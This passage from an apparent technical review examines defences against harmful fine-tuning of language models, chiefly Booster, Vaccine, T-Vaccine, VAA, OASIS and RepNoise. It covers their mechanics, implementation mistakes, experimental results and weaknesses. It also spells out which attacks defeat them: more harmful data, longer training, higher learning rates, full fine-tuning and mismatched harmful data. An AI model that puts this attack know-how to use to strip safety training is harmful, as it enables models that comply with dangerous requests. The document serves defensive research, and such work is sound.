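When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster automatically, they searched values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 20, $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and LoRA ranks from 8 to 64, but allowed only one or two epochs. Even with the largest dataset and smallest batch size in their search, training lasts at most 5,000 steps, half as many as in the published Booster recipe. Their tuned versions therefore differ from the original in training length as well as in $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

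In the original experiments, alignment with Booster took 1.86 hours and 57.86 GB of GPU memory, compared with 0.54 hours and 49.33 GB for plain training. Booster's three gradient computations per step explain most of the extra time. RepNoise, another alignment-stage defence, took 2.69 hours and 72.47 GB. The user's fine-tuning afterwards took 0.10 hours with or without Booster, so a provider needs the extra time and memory only once for each model it hardens, however many users it serves.

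Huang and colleagues attribute the extra 8.53 GB to the three stored gradients and the additional batch of harmful data. The gradients can't account for much of it, because even if LoRA were attached to every large matrix in Llama2-7B's layers, rank 32 would give about 80 million trainable parameters, and three gradients of that size would take less than 1 GB at four bytes per value. Harmful answers may be longer than refusals and so need more memory during each pass, but the paper doesn't break down the memory use.

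In full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, the stored gradients would add at least 42 GB of memory. The loop above holds at least three more gradient copies than plain training does, and each copy takes 14 GB at two bytes per number.

### Mistakes that raise no error

A faulty version of this loop will usually still run, and the alignment loss will still fall. The training libraries' documentation describes how they add, divide and clip gradients. The Booster paper doesn't test implementation errors, so the effect of these operations on Booster has to be calculated.

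For the calculations, suppose LoRA is attached to two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, a common arrangement. At rank 32, this gives about 16.8 million trainable parameters in 128 small matrices.

Booster divides the harmful gradient by its length, computed over all trainable parameters together. If the code instead normalises each of the 128 matrices separately, each matrix moves by 0.1 and the whole step has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{128}$, or about 1.1. In the Booster paper's tests, the defence had already failed at a step length of 0.5.

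Splitting a model across GPUs can cause a milder version of the same mistake. With PyTorch's *fully sharded data parallel*, each device holds only part of the gradient. If eight devices hold parts of equal length and each divides by the length of its own part, the step is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times too long. In the other common arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. The program must then average the harmful gradients across GPUs before the simulated step, or each copy will take a different step. The sketch above would need to be changed to do this, because PyTorch's usual multi-GPU wrapper averages gradients only when `backward()` stores them.

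**Gradient accumulation.** When a large batch doesn't fit in memory, a trainer can process several small batches, add up their gradients and update the weights once, as Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* describes. If a Booster step reads the stored gradient partway through, the value will include gradients from the earlier small batches.

Gradient accumulation can still cause errors when each gradient is read cleanly. Normalising a gradient isn't linear, so the simulated steps for several small batches don't average out to the step for the large batch. To reproduce the large-batch update, the program has to process all the harmful batches, take one simulated step and then process them all again. Hugging Face's trainer also divides a custom loss by the number of accumulation steps, unless that loss accounts for the number of tokens across the whole accumulated batch. With four accumulation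 steps, if the trainer divides the alignment loss but not the harmful losses that the programmer computes separately, a $\lambda$ of 5 has the effect of 20.

Some models use dropout, which switches off a different random part of the network on each training pass. Booster's penalty depends on a small difference between two gradients computed on harmful data, and using different dropout patterns for the two adds noise that may be much larger than that difference. The noise tends to average out over many steps, but AdamW takes smaller steps where gradients are noisy, so the penalty is still weakened. Turning dropout off or using the same random seed for both passes fixes this. Drawing a new harmful batch for the second pass creates the same kind of noise.

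Booster's simulated step can be lost to rounding in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in model training. A step of length 0.1, spread over 16.8 million numbers, changes each by about 0.000024 on average, but neighbouring bfloat16 values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. Most changes to weights of that size would therefore round to zero, making the two harmful gradients nearly equal and reducing Booster to something close to plain training. The training curve would still look normal, because the optimiser's own updates are much larger at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Keeping the adapter and its gradients in 32-bit precision avoids the problem. Restoring the weights from a saved copy, rather than adding the step back, also avoids a small rounding error at every iteration.

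Trainers often clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. The default limit is 1.0 in Sentence Transformers' *Training Arguments*, which inherits its settings from Hugging Face's trainer. Clipping the combined gradient only shortens the update, but clipping the two harmful gradients before subtracting them can eliminate the penalty. In the one-parameter bowl described earlier, the gradients were 6 and 5.8, so clipping both to 1 makes their difference zero.

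AdamW should receive only the combined gradient of the alignment loss and the penalty. If the program makes a separate update for each, with separate running averages, AdamW will rescale both to roughly the same size and $\lambda$ will have almost no effect. Even with the combined gradient, training departs from the published algorithm, because AdamW rescales each component of the gradient separately and so changes the direction of the update.

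The simulated step also differs from the attack's steps, because it follows the plain gradient while the later fine-tuning uses AdamW. For the example adapter, an AdamW step at the fine-tuning learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is usually no longer than about 0.04. The simulated step is two or three times as long and points in a somewhat different direction.

**LoRA.** The simulated step moves only the adapter. Let $G$ be the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to one full weight matrix, and $s$ the LoRA scaling factor. The adapter's gradients are then

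$$\nabla_B h = s\,G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A h = s\,B^\top G$$

The gradients for the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ can both be small while the full-weight gradient $G$ is large, if $A$ and $B$ are small or point away from the directions that matter most in $G$. Booster could therefore lower its penalty even though harmful loss would still fall quickly for somebody who trains the full weights or attaches a new adapter. Huang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results don't measure how much protection carries over to full fine-tuning. The rank and scaling factor also affect how much a step of 0.1 in the adapter changes the model's weights, so a value of $\alpha$ that works for one adapter may not suit another.

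Two quick tests would catch many of these mistakes. With $\alpha = 0$, the two harmful gradients should cancel and leave only the alignment gradient. Any remainder suggests dropout, mismatched batches or leftover gradients. With $\alpha$ at its normal value, the simulated step should lower the harmful loss on the same batch by about $\alpha$ times the length of the harmful gradient. A drop near zero suggests rounding, and a drop much larger than expected suggests that the gradient was normalised wrongly.

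### Who can run it

Booster requires control of the training loop. Model developers, providers of fine-tuning services, and anyone with open weights and enough GPU memory have that control, but customers of a service that accepts only data and a few settings do not.

A few services now let customers write their own loss functions while the service runs the GPUs. One is Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines. Its customers can define a loss in Python, but Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* specifies that the function receives only the training data and the model's log-probabilities. Tinker first computes the log-probabilities on its server. The customer's computer then works out how the loss $L$ changes with each one, and the server uses those values as weights in a second pass:

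$$\nabla_w L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log p_i}\,\nabla_w \log p_i$$

This gives the exact gradient for any differentiable loss based on the log-probabilities. It takes 1.5 times the usual computation and up to three times the usual running time. But every term in the sum comes from the same weights $w$, and Booster also needs a gradient at $w'$, which no function of the log-probabilities at $w$ can provide.

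A customer would therefore need a way to shift the weights between passes. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the reference for Tinker's training commands, lists commands for computing gradients, taking an AdamW step, and saving and reloading weights, but none for adding a chosen vector to the weights or combining gradients from two sets of weights. A customer could take an AdamW step on harmful data and then reload the earlier checkpoint, but this wouldn't be Booster's normalised step, and there is no documented way to carry the gradient computed at the shifted weights back to that checkpoint.

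Fireworks AI offers a custom-loss function with the same name and the same division of work between the customer's machine and remote GPUs. Customers can also add up gradients from several calls before one optimiser step, according to Fireworks AI's *custom train step*. This could combine $\nabla f(w)$ with $\lambda\nabla h(w)$, but the third gradient is still missing. So, as documented, custom losses on these services support objectives that depend on the model's current probabilities, but not Booster.

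The same flexibility makes such services harder to defend. A Tinker customer chooses the loss, the learning rate and the weight decay. A provider that hardens a model with Booster and then offers it through an interface like this must expect a much wider range of attacks than if customers could only upload data.

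## What Booster's own experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested Booster by simulating a fine-tuning service. They first trained Llama2-7B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B to refuse harmful requests, as the provider would, with and without Booster's penalty. They then acted as a customer, fine-tuning each model on a small dataset that mixed an ordinary task with harmful examples, and counted the unsafe answers.

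### The simulated customer

By default the customer uploads 1,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful. The provider trains on them for 20 epochs in batches of ten, a total of 2,000 steps. The ordinary examples come from one of four tasks: SST2, AG News (sorting news stories into four topics), GSM8K (maths problems), or AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions with answers written by GPT-4). The harmful score comes from 1,000 harmful prompts that the model has not seen. The results below are for Llama2-7B and SST2 unless otherwise noted.

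The defender's harmful data, the attacker's harmful data and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails, whose creators also built the classifier that marks answers as unsafe. The attacker's examples are different from the defender's but have the same distribution, which Huang lists in the slides as an assumption of the threat model. This helps the defence because the simulated harmful steps closely resemble the real ones, but a provider can't count on this similarity. When *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) took the attack data from two other collections, Booster's harmful scores at a 10% share of harmful data were 18.2 and 26.8, well above the 8.3 that the Booster paper reported with matching data.

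### Results on small uploads

The table shows what happened as the harmful share of a 1,000-example upload rose. Vaccine is an earlier alignment-stage defence from the same team.

| Harmful share | Harmful score: plain training | Harmful score: Vaccine | Harmful score: Booster | Task accuracy: plain training | Task accuracy: Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 81.54 | 92.89 |
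| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 91.74 | 92.32 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 93.12 | 93.23 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 | 92.66 | 93.35 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 | 92.89 | 93.35 |
| Average | 33.58 | 28.20 | 10.94 | 90.39 | 93.03 |

Booster cut the average harmful score by two thirds, but its advantage shrank as the share of harmful fine-tuning data grew. When 5% of the data was harmful, Booster's model gave 22% as many unsafe answers as the undefended baseline, and at 20% it gave 41% as many. With a harmful score of 8.3, the model still answered about one in twelve harmful prompts unsafely, so a provider would also want other safeguards.

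Booster didn't reduce task accuracy, but its 2.64-point average lead over the undefended model overstates how much it helped. Nearly all of that lead comes from the run with no harmful data, where the undefended model scored only 81.54%. Over the four runs with harmful data, Booster's average lead is less than half a point. Huang and colleagues suspect that plain training had overfitted the undefended model to its alignment data and taught it to refuse harmless questions. The results fit this explanation, since replacing 50 ordinary examples with harmful ones, all of which train the model to answer, raised the undefended model's accuracy by ten points.

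Booster also worked well on the other two models at the default 10% share of harmful data. It lowered Gemma2-9B's harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 and Qwen2-7B's from 25.5 to 1.6, with task accuracy of 95.64% for Qwen2-7B. The 1.6 is the best result in the main comparisons, but it may not carry over even to a similar model. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a harmful score of 59.8 for Booster on the newer Qwen2.5-7B at the same share of harmful data.

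Huang and colleagues also checked whether Booster damages general reasoning. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma2-9B solved 13.4% of GSM8K problems after Booster and 13.8% after plain safety training. They conclude that Booster does little harm, which is true relative to plain training. But the same model reached about 59% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with or without Booster, so both versions scored far below their ability in the first test. Comparing them at such low scores could easily miss a real loss in reasoning.

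### Results on larger uploads

Protection weakened considerably when the customer uploaded more data. The harmful share stayed at 10% in these runs, and larger uploads meant more harmful examples and more training steps.

| Examples uploaded | Training steps | Harmful score: plain training | Harmful score: Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
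| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 50.9 |

The undefended model levelled off at about 75. Booster's model was still getting worse when the experiment stopped at 2,500 examples, and its last increase was its largest.

One way to read these figures is that Booster delayed the damage. With 2,000 examples, Booster's model scored 33.6, almost exactly what the undefended model scored with 1,000. With 2,500 it scored 50.9, which the undefended model would have reached, by interpolation, at about 1,300. So on this task Booster roughly doubled the data needed to do the same damage. The delay was shorter on GSM8K, where Booster's model scored 38.5 with 2,000 examples and the undefended model would have reached that score at about 1,400. Vaccine did slightly better there, at 36.9.

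The two tables also include two uploads with the same number of harmful examples. An upload of 1,000 with a 20% harmful share and one of 2,000 with a 10% share both contain 200, and the model trains on each harmful example 20 times. Booster's score was 25.5 for the smaller upload and 33.6 for the larger, so adding 1,000 harmless examples gave no extra protection. The longer run may even have done more damage, perhaps because AdamW's steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient, so twice as many steps can move the weights further. This is only suggestive, because there was just one run of each kind.

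### Results on other tasks

Booster worked about as well on AG News as on SST2, lowering the harmful score from 30.7 to 7.1. On GSM8K, the main comparison across tasks shows a drop from 14.8 to 6.4, nominally at the default 10% share of harmful data. These figures probably come from a 5% share, because the harmful scores and accuracies for both plain training and RepNoise match the appendix's 5% results exactly. At a 10% share, the appendix shows a drop from 23.2 to 9.5, a similar relative improvement against a stronger attack.

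On AlpacaEval, Booster hardly lowered the harmful score, which was 36.7 compared with 40.7 for the undefended model. RepNoise scored 36.5 and Vaccine 43.4, so all three alignment-stage defences failed. Lisa, which acts during the user's fine-tuning, kept the score to 14.3. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues report a similar result for Booster, with 36.9 against 39.5 for the undefended model.

AlpacaEval differs from the other tasks in two ways that could explain Booster's failure there, and the experiments don't separate them. Training lasted much longer, at 7,000 steps (700 examples for 100 epochs), and Booster had already weakened badly on SST2 by 5,000 steps. The second difference is that AlpacaEval's ordinary examples train the model to give full, helpful answers to whatever it is asked, whereas those in SST2 and AG News train it to reply with a label. Giving full answers is much closer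 to complying with a harmful request, and training on the similar Alpaca dataset weakens refusals even without harmful examples. A run on AlpacaEval with no harmful examples would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

This is the most worrying result for a provider, because many customers want a model that follows open-ended instructions in a particular style. Few customers pay for fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of film reviews, though the task is convenient for testing.

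### Sensitivity to the defender's settings

Huang and colleagues varied three of Booster's settings one at a time and repeated the default attack. The table gives the harmful score after each run.

| Setting | Value and resulting harmful score |
|---|---|
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 0: 27.0; 0.1: 25.6; 1: 26.0; **5: 8.3**; 10: 6.0; 20: 5.2; 50: 23.4; 100: 77.2 |
| Simulated step $\alpha$ | 0: 31.8; 0.01: 4.7; **0.1: 8.3**; 0.5: 72.4; 1: 78.0; 5: 75.3 |
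| Harmful examples held by the defender | 5: 65.9; 10: 61.0; 20: 54.0; 50: 5.1; 100: 2.3; 500: 5.0; **5,000: 4.0** |

The defaults are in bold. The defence is fairly stable around them, and any $\lambda$ from 5 to 20 gives a low score. Outside the working range, Booster can be much worse than no defence. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the model gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as the undefended baseline. Fine-tune accuracy was still about the same as with the defaults (92.66% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 93.58% at $\lambda = 100$), so a provider would have to run a trial attack on its own hardened model to notice the problem.

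The results for $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ don't match the small-step calculation, in which the strength of the penalty depends on the product $\lambda\alpha$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the product is 0.1, and the score of 26.0 shows almost no protection. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the product is only 0.05, yet the score was 4.7. This 21-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Either a step of 0.1 is already too long for the approximation, or something else in the training contributes to the effect, such as numerical noise in the small difference between two gradients. A gradient-size penalty therefore doesn't fully explain the results, at least for the model that Huang and colleagues trained.

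The number of harmful examples has an even sharper threshold. The defence worked with 50 examples, which a provider could easily collect. With 20, the harmful score was 54.0, well above the 33.7 of the undefended model. Huang and colleagues explain that so few examples can't approximate the real harmful perturbation. That would explain why the defence didn't help, but not why it made the model worse. One possibility is that the model memorised the harmful answers. If the alignment stage kept its usual length, each of the 20 examples came up about 5,000 times, perhaps enough to bring the model to the equivalent of the bottom of the bowl in the one-parameter example. The harmful losses from these runs would test this idea, but the published results include only the scores after the attack. Memorisation also doesn't explain why 50 examples, each repeated about 2,000 times, were enough for the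 defence to work.

Booster needs far more refusals than harmful examples. In separate runs, Huang and colleagues used 500 alignment examples instead of 5,000. Booster's harmful score rose to 26.6 on the default attack and to 71.8 on the 2,500-example upload, close to the undefended model's ceiling. This fits the earlier point that the alignment loss has to supply the refusals. But if the number of epochs stayed the same, the alignment stage was also ten times shorter, so the smaller dataset may not be the only cause.

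### How much single runs vary

In the bottom row of the sensitivity table, Booster scored 4.0 with 5,000 harmful examples and every other setting at its default. Oddly, the same nominal configuration scored 8.3 in all the other comparisons.

Scores from plain training vary by a similar amount. Setting either $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ to zero removes the penalty, so those two runs should match the undefended baseline, but the three scores are 27.0, 31.8 and 33.7.

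Huang and colleagues give one number per setting, without error bars, and don't explain the differences. The choice of test prompts can't account for much of them. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 8.3 has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the difference between 8.3 and 4.0 is about four times its standard error. The variation more likely comes from training, for instance the random seed or the sample of harmful examples, unless the runs differed in some unreported way. Its size is in line with the typical change of 5 points that Cao and colleagues saw when they repeated fine-tuning runs with another seed.

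Differences of four to seven points between single runs are therefore weak evidence. These include the apparent advantage of $\alpha = 0.01$ over 0.1, the ranking of $\lambda$ values between 5 and 20, and all of Booster's improvement on AlpacaEval. Variation of this size doesn't undermine the main result, because the 25-point gap between Booster and plain training on SST2 is several times larger. Nguyen and colleagues, who averaged three seeds, also found a large reduction on SST2, from 36.3 to 14.3. But the exact figure of 8.3 is uncertain, because a second run of the same recipe could halve it or, presumably, raise it by a similar amount.

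### A test for a service, not for published weights

In these attacks, Huang and colleagues mainly varied what a customer of a fine-tuning service can choose: the task, the amount of data and the share of it that is harmful. They kept the learning rate and optimiser fixed, always used LoRA, and changed the number of epochs only for AlpacaEval. This design is reasonable for a fine-tuning service, and the experiments give good evidence that in that setting Booster reduces the damage from small uploads in which up to about a tenth of the examples are harmful and the ordinary task is narrow. A provider could also use the results to set limits, for example by capping training steps at a number where its own trial attacks still fail.

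The results don't support using Booster to protect an open-weight model. None of the attacks on Booster's models used harmful data alone, a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning, and the upload-size experiment suggests that protection would keep weakening with longer training. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster's harmful score rose substantially with more epochs and with a higher learning rate.

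Huang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had broken TAR and RepNoise in "corner attack cases", and argue that work on alignment-stage defences should continue anyway. But an unusual learning rate is a corner case only when the provider, rather than the attacker, chooses the rate.

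## Other objectives applied before release: perturbations, erased representations and longer simulated attacks

Booster's penalty measures how much an attacker would gain from one short training step on harmful data. A developer can also harden a model before release by training it to keep refusing despite perturbations, or by erasing the internal features that harmful training would build on. TAR and a defence proposed in June 2026 simulate a much longer attack than Booster does. These objectives need different data from Booster's and fail in different ways.

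### Refusing under the worst small disturbance

Vaccine, the earlier defence from Booster's team, uses no harmful data. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, ran alignment data through Llama2-7B before and after fine-tuning and compared the outputs of its attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. Fine-tuning had shifted these outputs, and the shift grew with the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set. They call this harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it causes the loss of safety, because the shifted outputs may no longer carry the right information about the prompt.

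Vaccine therefore trains the model to refuse even under the worst small disturbance of its activations:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} f(w, \epsilon)$$

Here $f(w,\epsilon)$ is the alignment loss when the training program adds a vector $\epsilon_l$ to the output of each layer $l$. The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for all these vectors together, and $\rho$ limits their combined length. Finding the exact worst case would be too expensive, so each training step approximates it:

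1. Run a batch of alignment data through the model and compute the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to each layer's activations $e_l$.
2. Set $\epsilon_l = \rho\,\nabla_{e_l} f / \lVert\nabla_e f\rVert$, where the denominator is the length of the gradient over all layers together.
3. Run the same batch again, adding $\epsilon_l$ at each layer, and compute the gradient with respect to the weights.
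4. Update the weights with this second gradient.

Substituting the disturbance from step 2 into a first-order expansion gives

$$f(w,\epsilon) \approx f(w) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_e f(w)\rVert$$

Vaccine, like Booster, penalises the size of a gradient, but it uses the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to activations, whereas Booster uses the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to weights. Vaccine avoids Booster's problem with places where the harmful loss is low and flat, because a defender wants the alignment loss to be low and flat. However, Vaccine's objective contains no information about which way harmful data will push the model.

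In the paper's tests on SST2, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8 when 5% of the user's data was harmful, and from 60.0 to 56.6 at 20%. These scores are high partly because the models didn't start out very safe. The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before any user fine-tuning, and the plainly trained model scored 48.6 after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. The experiment therefore measures how well Vaccine preserves rather weak safety training.

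The Vaccine paper also argues that drift raises the alignment loss, which makes the model unsafe. Its results fit poorly with the claim that a higher alignment loss makes the model unsafe. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the alignment loss after fine-tuning from 0.044 to 0.0075, yet the harmful score was 54.4 in both cases. Raising $\rho$ to 10 lowered the score to 44.2 and fine-tune accuracy by 5.4 points, while the alignment loss hardly changed. Vaccine may therefore work for a reason that the average alignment loss doesn't capture.

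The direction of the disturbance seems to matter, since random noise never gave both a lower harmful score and a higher fine-tune accuracy than the gradient-based disturbance. The second pass roughly doubles training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama2-7B, and adds about 0.1 GB of memory.

### Choosing the layers, the examples and the direction

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbing only some of a model's layers works better than perturbing all of them. Perturbing roughly the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6 after the attack, compared with 23.75 for perturbing all 32. The last ten layers had comparatively small gradients on harmful data, which the paper takes as a sign that those layers matter less for safety.

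Their method, T-Vaccine, measures the length $s_l$ of the harmful-loss gradient at each layer's activations, and repeats the measurement at regular intervals. It turns the lengths into probabilities:

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_j s_j}$$

At each training step, T-Vaccine samples eight layers according to these probabilities, freezes the others, and applies Vaccine's two passes to those eight. It needs harmful data (200 examples in the experiments) only to choose layers. It never trains on the harmful answers or simulates an attack with them.

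Over five uploads whose harmful share ranged from 0 to 40%, the average harmful score was 19.8 for T-Vaccine, 28.0 for Vaccine and 39.5 for plain training. At a 40% share, T-Vaccine's score reached 48.3. Its fine-tune accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than plain training's. T-Vaccine leaves some layers undisturbed and also freezes them, but disturbing the first 20 layers gave almost the same score as T-Vaccine's 15.0 under the default attack, which suggests that the location of the disturbance accounts for most of the gain. Freezing reduces the memory needed for training to 23.45 GB, compared with Vaccine's 34.25 GB, so T-Vaccine fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

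Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* that fine-tuning damages some refusals more than others. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data and repeatedly tested it on the prompts in its alignment data. They put an example in a "vulnerable" group if the model ever gave a harmful answer to its prompt. Mostly the same examples failed regardless of the user's task or the share of harmful data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it gives little weight to the vulnerable group, which is the smaller of the two.

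Their method, VAA, defines an objective for each group $i$:

$$F_i(w) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(w) + \lambda\,\ell_i\!\left(w + \alpha\frac{\nabla \ell_i(w)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_i(w)\rVert}\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the alignment loss on that group. The second term is the loss after a small change in the weights that makes refusals less likely. VAA raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to refuse under disturbance. Across the groups, VAA minimises the worse of the two objectives, $\min_w \max_i F_i(w)$.

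To do this with less computation, the program draws one group per step, with probability $q_i$. It then multiplies that group's $q_i$ by $\exp(\eta_q F_i/q_i)$ and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As a result, the program draws high-loss groups more often. Dividing by $q_i$ corrects for updating groups with a higher $q_i$ more often.

VAA's formula resembles Booster's, but whereas Booster takes a step down the harmful loss and penalises the drop, VAA takes a step up the alignment loss and trains the model to refuse at the resulting weights. For small $\alpha$, $F_i$ is about $\ell_i + \lambda\alpha\lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert$. The second term is the gradient penalty that Zhao, Zhang and Hu used to improve performance on new data, and VAA applies it to refusals.

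Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B with full fine-tuning, which the Booster paper doesn't test. Averaged over SST2, AG News, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, the harmful score was 34.5 for plain training, 34.8 for Booster and 24.8 for VAA. On AlpacaEval, Booster scored 40.2, worse than plain training's 30.5, while VAA scored 27.1. Booster's scores depend on how well its $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ suited full fine-tuning, so these results aren't decisive evidence that VAA is the better objective. VAA also helped when the user's SST2 data contained nothing harmful, scoring 12.4 against 23.1 for plain training.

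Half of VAA's gain on SST2 seems to come from the disturbance and half from the grouping. Plain training gave a harmful score of 32.9, VAA without groups 26.4, and the full method 20.0. Training on only the vulnerable examples gave 29.3, much worse than the full method. The groups found with Llama 2 also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which had a harmful score of 22.1 after five epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 33.1 for plain training. A developer might therefore be able to sort its alignment data once and reuse the groups for several models.

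A more recent method changes the direction of the disturbance. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, argue that the disturbances in earlier defences often conflict with harmful gradients, and that training with them can then help the model acquire the harmful features it is supposed to resist. OASIS makes each disturbance orthogonal to the harmful gradient. For a disturbance $\delta$ and a harmful gradient $g$, the usual projection is

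$$\delta_\perp = \delta - \frac{\delta^\top g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

Moving by $\delta_\perp$ leaves the harmful loss unchanged to first order. Like T-Vaccine, OASIS concentrates on layers it selects as important for safety. Tang and colleagues report harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competing defences, across four models and three tasks (SST2, GSM8K and AG News).

OASIS excludes the harmful gradient direction from its perturbations, even though harmful fine-tuning moves a model in that direction. It trains the model to refuse after other perturbations, so the defence relies on that training carrying over to the excluded direction.

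### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine acts on the alignment loss and Booster adds a separate penalty on harmful data, so a developer can use both. Huang and colleagues, in an appendix to the Booster paper, write the combined objective as

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} f(w,\epsilon) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

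The disturbance $\epsilon$ doesn't appear in the bracket, so the worst case is the same as in Vaccine alone. Each training step takes four passes, two on alignment data as in Vaccine and two on harmful data as in Booster.

Vaccine+Booster was tested with only 500 alignment examples, the setting in which Booster on its own had done badly. Over uploads of 500 to 2,500 examples, the average harmful score was 62.12 for Vaccine, 45.08 for Booster and 41.20 for the combination. The combination scored 2.8 to 6.2 points lower than Booster at all five sizes. This is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because each method was presumably used to harden one model, which was then attacked five times. A lucky alignment run would help at every size. At 2,500 examples the combination still scored 68.7, so it didn't make up for too little refusal training.

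*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tests almost the same update under the name VaccineBooster. After an attack with 500 harmful examples, VaccineBooster's outputs averaged 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. But VaccineBooster refused only 20% of harmful prompts, while Booster refused 50%. The proposed explanation is that disturbing activations mainly affects what the model writes, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves its refusals.

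This evidence is too weak to support that division of labour. The test used ten prompts, so the 20% and 50% refusal rates represent two and five refusals. A second run of the same VaccineBooster recipe produced four refusals. The test also lacked an undefended baseline.

Another problem is that the experiments set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 0.001, which is 1/5,000 of Booster's default. In the Booster paper, even a $\lambda$ of 1 gave almost no protection. The training also ran in bfloat16, where rounding can erase much of the simulated step. So the "Booster" in this comparison may have been little more than ordinary refusal training, and the hybrid little more than Vaccine.

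### Erasing what harmful training would build on

The defences so far leave the model's knowledge of harmful answers in place and try to stop an attacker from bringing it out. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to remove it. Their method, RepNoise, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. If the activations $Z$ at some layer contain no information about the input $X$, no later layer can use them to work out the answer $Y$. Information theory expresses this as an inequality between amounts of shared information:

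$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

Driving the right-hand side towards zero therefore limits the left. The training loss has three parts:

$$\ell_{\text{harmless}}(w) + a\,\ell_{\text{noise}}(w) - b\,h(w)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless data, which preserves the model's general abilities. The second measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. The third subtracts the loss on harmful text, so training raises that loss. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance among the terms.

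At each step, the program runs harmful prompts with compliant answers through the model and collects the activations at every layer. It measures how far these activations are from random samples using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of points within each set to the similarity of points across the two sets. It then updates the weights to reduce this distance and the other two terms together.

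RepNoise aims to remove harmful information from the model's representations, so that an attacker has nothing to build on, however many fine-tuning steps they take. Booster's penalty doesn't constrain activations directly, so it can be low even if the model represents harmful text in full detail, as long as one short step on harmful data barely reduces the loss on that data.

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with harmful data alone, a harsher test than the mixed uploads in the Booster paper. They varied the learning rate and the number of examples. The scores are average ratings, from 0 to 1, from a harmfulness classifier.

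| Defence | 1,000 examples, lowest learning rate | 10,000 examples, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine ($\rho = 1$) | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Raising the harmful loss without adding noise gave some protection against the mildest attack and none against the strongest, so most of the protection comes from the noise term. The hardened model kept its general abilities, scoring 45% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU compared with 46% before, and it learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did.

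The protection depends on changing the network's early layers. With the earliest layers frozen during the defence, the model scored 0.73 after the mildest attack, worse than with no defence. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made little difference. Without the noise term, the changes were concentrated in the last layers. The authors suggest that an attacker can quickly undo such changes because the earlier layers still represent harmful text in a usable form.

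Similarly, linear probes were less accurate at recognising harmful text from the activations of a RepNoise model, and harmful fine-tuning did not restore their accuracy. In the models that Cao and colleagues studied, by contrast, the information that a request was harmful survived almost intact. The RepNoise model may still hold such information, though, because a network can store it in a form that a linear probe misses.

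The RepNoise paper reports that the defence held up against whole categories of harm withheld from its training, with scores of at most 0.14. But those categories came from BeaverTails, like the data that RepNoise trained on. The paper also reports that a different collection of harmful questions could break the defence, as could higher learning rates with more data. Training on harmful questions also gave no protection against later training on toxic text.

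The results also seem to depend heavily on the set-up. In the Booster paper's default test, where lower scores are better, RepNoise scored 32.1, hardly better than the 33.7 for plain training. Li and colleagues suggest in their survey that alignment-stage defences may share limits against adaptive attacks, since methods as different as RepNoise and Vaccine both weaken as attacks get stronger.

### Making the attack end badly

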